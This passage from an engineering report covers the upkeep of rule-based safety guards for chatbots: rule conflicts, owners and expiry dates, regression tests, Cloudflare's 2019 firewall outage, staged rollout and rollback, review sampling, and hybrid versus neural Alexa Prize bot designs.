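| 50 | 1,225 | 20 hours | 12,250 | 124,750 |
| 500 | 124,750 | One working year | 1,247,500 | 12,497,500 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 104 working years | 124,975,000 | 1,249,975,000 |

If the stack can reliably identify the language of each message, supporting ten languages takes ten times the work of supporting one. If users mix languages, or the stack can't identify the language of a short message, every rule has to run on every message. A German rule for "Gift" (poison) then also matches English messages about birthday gifts. The work grows about a hundredfold, because each language's rules have to be checked against text in all ten languages.

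In 2019, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, had 3,868 rules in its firewall, or about 7.5 million pairs of rules. Its engineers handled 476 change requests in 60 days (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*).

Nobody can check millions of rule pairs by hand, but a fixed ranking of categories makes most of those checks unnecessary. Two rules conflict only if they call for different actions, and the ranking determines which action the bot takes. The companion bot's policy has eight categories, which form 28 pairs. With 500 rules, the team can test each rule by itself and each pair of categories once, for 528 tests in one language and 5,280 in ten.

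This works only if no rule can change the text that other rules read or switch another rule off. An allow list that cancels any flag on a message containing "film" would bring back all the pairs. The team can also run every rule on a month of stored messages, without stopping at the first match, and read the messages that matched rules from different categories. This finds conflicts that occur in practice, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

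### Owners and expiry dates

A rule without a recorded purpose is hard to delete, because nobody knows what might go wrong without it. Each rule therefore needs a short record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pattern | "why should i", then "vote for" or "vote against", then any name on the candidate list |
| Action | Decline to take sides and say where to find each candidate's program |
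| Owner | The elections editor |
| Reason | Unequal answers about two candidates |
| Must match | "why should i vote for" with each name in turn |
| Must not match | "why did people vote for brexit" |
| Expires | Two weeks after the election |

The owner should be a role, since people leave. On the expiry date, the owner decides whether to keep, change or delete the rule. If the owner does nothing, a rule about an election can safely expire, but a rule that detects a crisis phrase should stay active until somebody decides otherwise. If each rule is reviewed once a year, 500 rules require about ten reviews a week, which takes less than two hours at ten minutes each. A team with 5,000 rules has good reason to delete some, since reviewing them all would take 16 hours a week.

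Prepared replies need the same treatment, particularly any that contain a phone number, a name or a legal claim.

### A regression set built from past failures

Each time the team confirms a failure, it should add the message to a regression set, the tests it reruns before every release. Each entry includes the earlier turns of the conversation and the action the stack should have taken. The set should include false alarms as well as misses, because testing only for misses tends to make the guard stricter with each fix.

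The team has to run the set through the whole stack, and more than once where a generative model writes the reply. If a failure occurs one time in ten, the team needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it.

A perfect score means that old mistakes haven't come back, but it gives little idea of how many new ones there are. The expected actions also go out of date. When California's new rules for children start in July 2027, some replies that used to be right will become violations. Each entry should name the policy row it tests, so that the team can find the entries to review when that row changes.

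### Cloudflare's 27 minutes

Cloudflare had a test suite like this, with requests the firewall should block and requests it should let through. On July 2, 2019, a new firewall rule passed all the tests and then took down the company's service worldwide.

The rule contained a regular expression that matched anything, then anything again, then an equals sign. Graham-Cumming shows that a backtracking engine needs 23 steps to match the simplified core of this expression against `x=x`. It needs 555 steps when 20 x's follow the equals sign, which is 24 times as many steps for about seven times as much text. On real web traffic, the full expression used up the processors on every machine that handled web requests, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

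The engineers had meant to run the rule silently at first, so it blocked nothing. But a rule in silent running still has to read every message, and reading was what this one did badly. Several other things had gone wrong before it:

- An engineer had removed a limit on processor use by mistake some weeks earlier, during work to make the firewall use less of it.
- The test suite checked whether rules matched correctly but not how long they took.
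- Cloudflare released its other software in stages, first to its own employees, then to a small group of non-paying customers, then to three test locations, then to everyone. Firewall rules skipped the stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks.

The release went out at 13:42 and reached Cloudflare's machines within seconds. Switching the firewall off took until 14:07. Staff first suspected an attack, and then couldn't log in to their control panel because it depended on the service that was down. Undoing the change as planned required building the whole firewall twice. Traffic recovered at 14:09.

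Cloudflare restored the limit, inspected all 3,868 rules, and planned to add timing to its tests and move to an engine with a guaranteed running time. It also decided to release rules in stages, but kept a way to send one everywhere at once during an active attack.

A chatbot team can release to its own staff, then to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The small stages reveal stalls and crashes almost at once but often miss rare mistakes. Suppose a new rule wrongly flags one acceptable message in 1,000, on a service with 100,000 messages a day. At the 1% stage it makes one mistake a day on average, and none on 37% of days. At 10% it makes about ten a day, which a reviewer would notice.

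The previous version should stay loaded so that the team can roll back quickly, using a switch that works even when the chatbot doesn't. Rules, thresholds and prepared replies have to be rolled back together, since an old rule may call for a reply that the new version deleted. Cloudflare could switch its firewall off because its other protections kept running. A companion bot would have much less protection left without its crisis check, so its team should return to the last good version instead of switching the check off.

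Amazon's two-hour fix for Alexa shows why a team also needs a fast way to release rules. An emergency rule could skip the normal release stages if it is narrow, passes the timing test and expires after a week. To keep it longer, the owner would have to put it through those stages.

### Reviewing flagged and passed messages

If reviewers read only flagged messages, they will find false alarms and never a miss. A team that can read 200 messages a week might divide them like this:

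- 80 flagged messages, spread across the rules and classifiers so that rarely used ones get some attention
- 80 passed messages with some sign of trouble, for instance because the user complained, asked the same thing again or left right after the reply
- 40 passed messages chosen at random

Of the passed messages, only the randomly chosen ones can reveal failures that leave none of the listed signs. Reading them also lets reviewers notice new slang and new subjects before a failure makes them obvious. Random reading finds few misses. If one passed message in 1,000 is a miss, reading 40 a week turns up about two a year. These are private conversations, so the team should remove names and limit who can read them.

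### Moving rules into the classifier

If a rule needs repeated fixes, such as an insult pattern that has gained five phrases and three exceptions in two months, the wording it targets is too unpredictable for a pattern. The messages that prompted those fixes are good training data for the classifier. The team should add similar harmless messages, much as HaloGuard's developers paired harmful answers with safe ones. It should also keep some of the failures out of training. Otherwise the regression set will measure only whether the classifier has memorized those failures.

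After retraining, the old rule can run silently for a while. If the classifier flags 300 consecutive messages that the rule correctly matches, the classifier probably misses fewer than 1% of such messages, and the team can delete the rule. Rules for explicit crisis phrases should stay even if the classifier passes this test.

### Hybrid and purely neural designs

All this upkeep is an argument for having fewer parts. The teams behind the Alexa Prize socialbots disagreed about how far to go.

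Hybrid bots combine hand-written conversations and rules with generative models. Pichl (2024), in *Natural Language Understanding in Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, describes four versions of the Czech bot Alquist. The team built it from separate components so that they could replace one and test the result quickly. But the hand-written part had one large structure for each topic. These structures became hard to maintain as they grew, so the team split them into small, reusable dialogues. *Alquist 5.0* also reports that designing and updating hand-written conversations takes considerable manual effort.

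The best measurement of the benefit of separate components comes from Amazon, which let teams in the 2023 contest release each component separately. This cut release time from 20 minutes to under five, and Johnston and colleagues estimate that it saved 195 days of development time over the contest. The estimate supports separating software components but is little evidence about hand-written rules, since Amazon gave every team the same toolkit, including teams with neural designs.

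Lins, Reddy and colleagues argue against the hybrid approach in *From Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders*. They point out that a hybrid bot's classifier may mistake the topic and pass the message to a component that can't answer it well. Such errors add up. If a reply depends on four steps that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all four are right only 81% of the time. Their own bot, NAM, which competed in 2023, instead has all its language models answer and another model rank the results. Lins and colleagues call this easy to code, simple to optimize and robust in new subjects.

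Their evidence for this is thin. They trained the BlenderBot model further on conversations they had generated with OpenAI's models. The share of tokens it predicted correctly rose from 57% to 71% on similar conversations but fell from 57% to 39% on a public collection, because the model had lost some of the old style while learning the new one. The paper doesn't compare the neural design with a hybrid. Errors can also spread through NAM, because a bad ranking discards a good reply, and the first ranker they tried gave poor results about 30% of the time.

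The contest results are at best weak evidence that hand-written conversation loses its advantage as models improve. Alquist won in 2021, and *Alquist 5.0* notes that no bot built almost entirely on large language models received an award that year. In 2023 Amazon gave second place to NAM and third to Alquist, behind a bot that, as *GauchoChat* (2023) explains, used generative models as its main source of replies. But the 2023 finals also judged what the bots showed on a screen, and the teams differed in many other ways.

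Neural designs weren't obviously simpler to get working, either. New teams in 2023 tried to build large language models into their bots from the start, and their first ratings were 0.3 stars below those of the previous contest's new teams, though they caught up before the semifinals. Johnston and colleagues attribute the low initial ratings to the engineering work, while the Alquist team thinks ChatGPT had raised users' expectations of every bot.

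NAM checked each message with a topic classifier for subjects such as politics, finance and medicine, then compared every sequence of one to seven words with a long list of banned terms. If either check flagged the message, NAM sent a prepared reply. The team revised these replies throughout the contest. In the version that worked best, the bot said it wasn't good at the subject and asked the user to choose another.

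The Alexa case supports both arguments. A classifier that recognized requests for reasons to vote for any candidate would probably have covered Harris without anyone adding her name. But after the video came out, a hand-written override let Amazon correct the answer within two hours, and retraining a model would almost certainly have taken longer.
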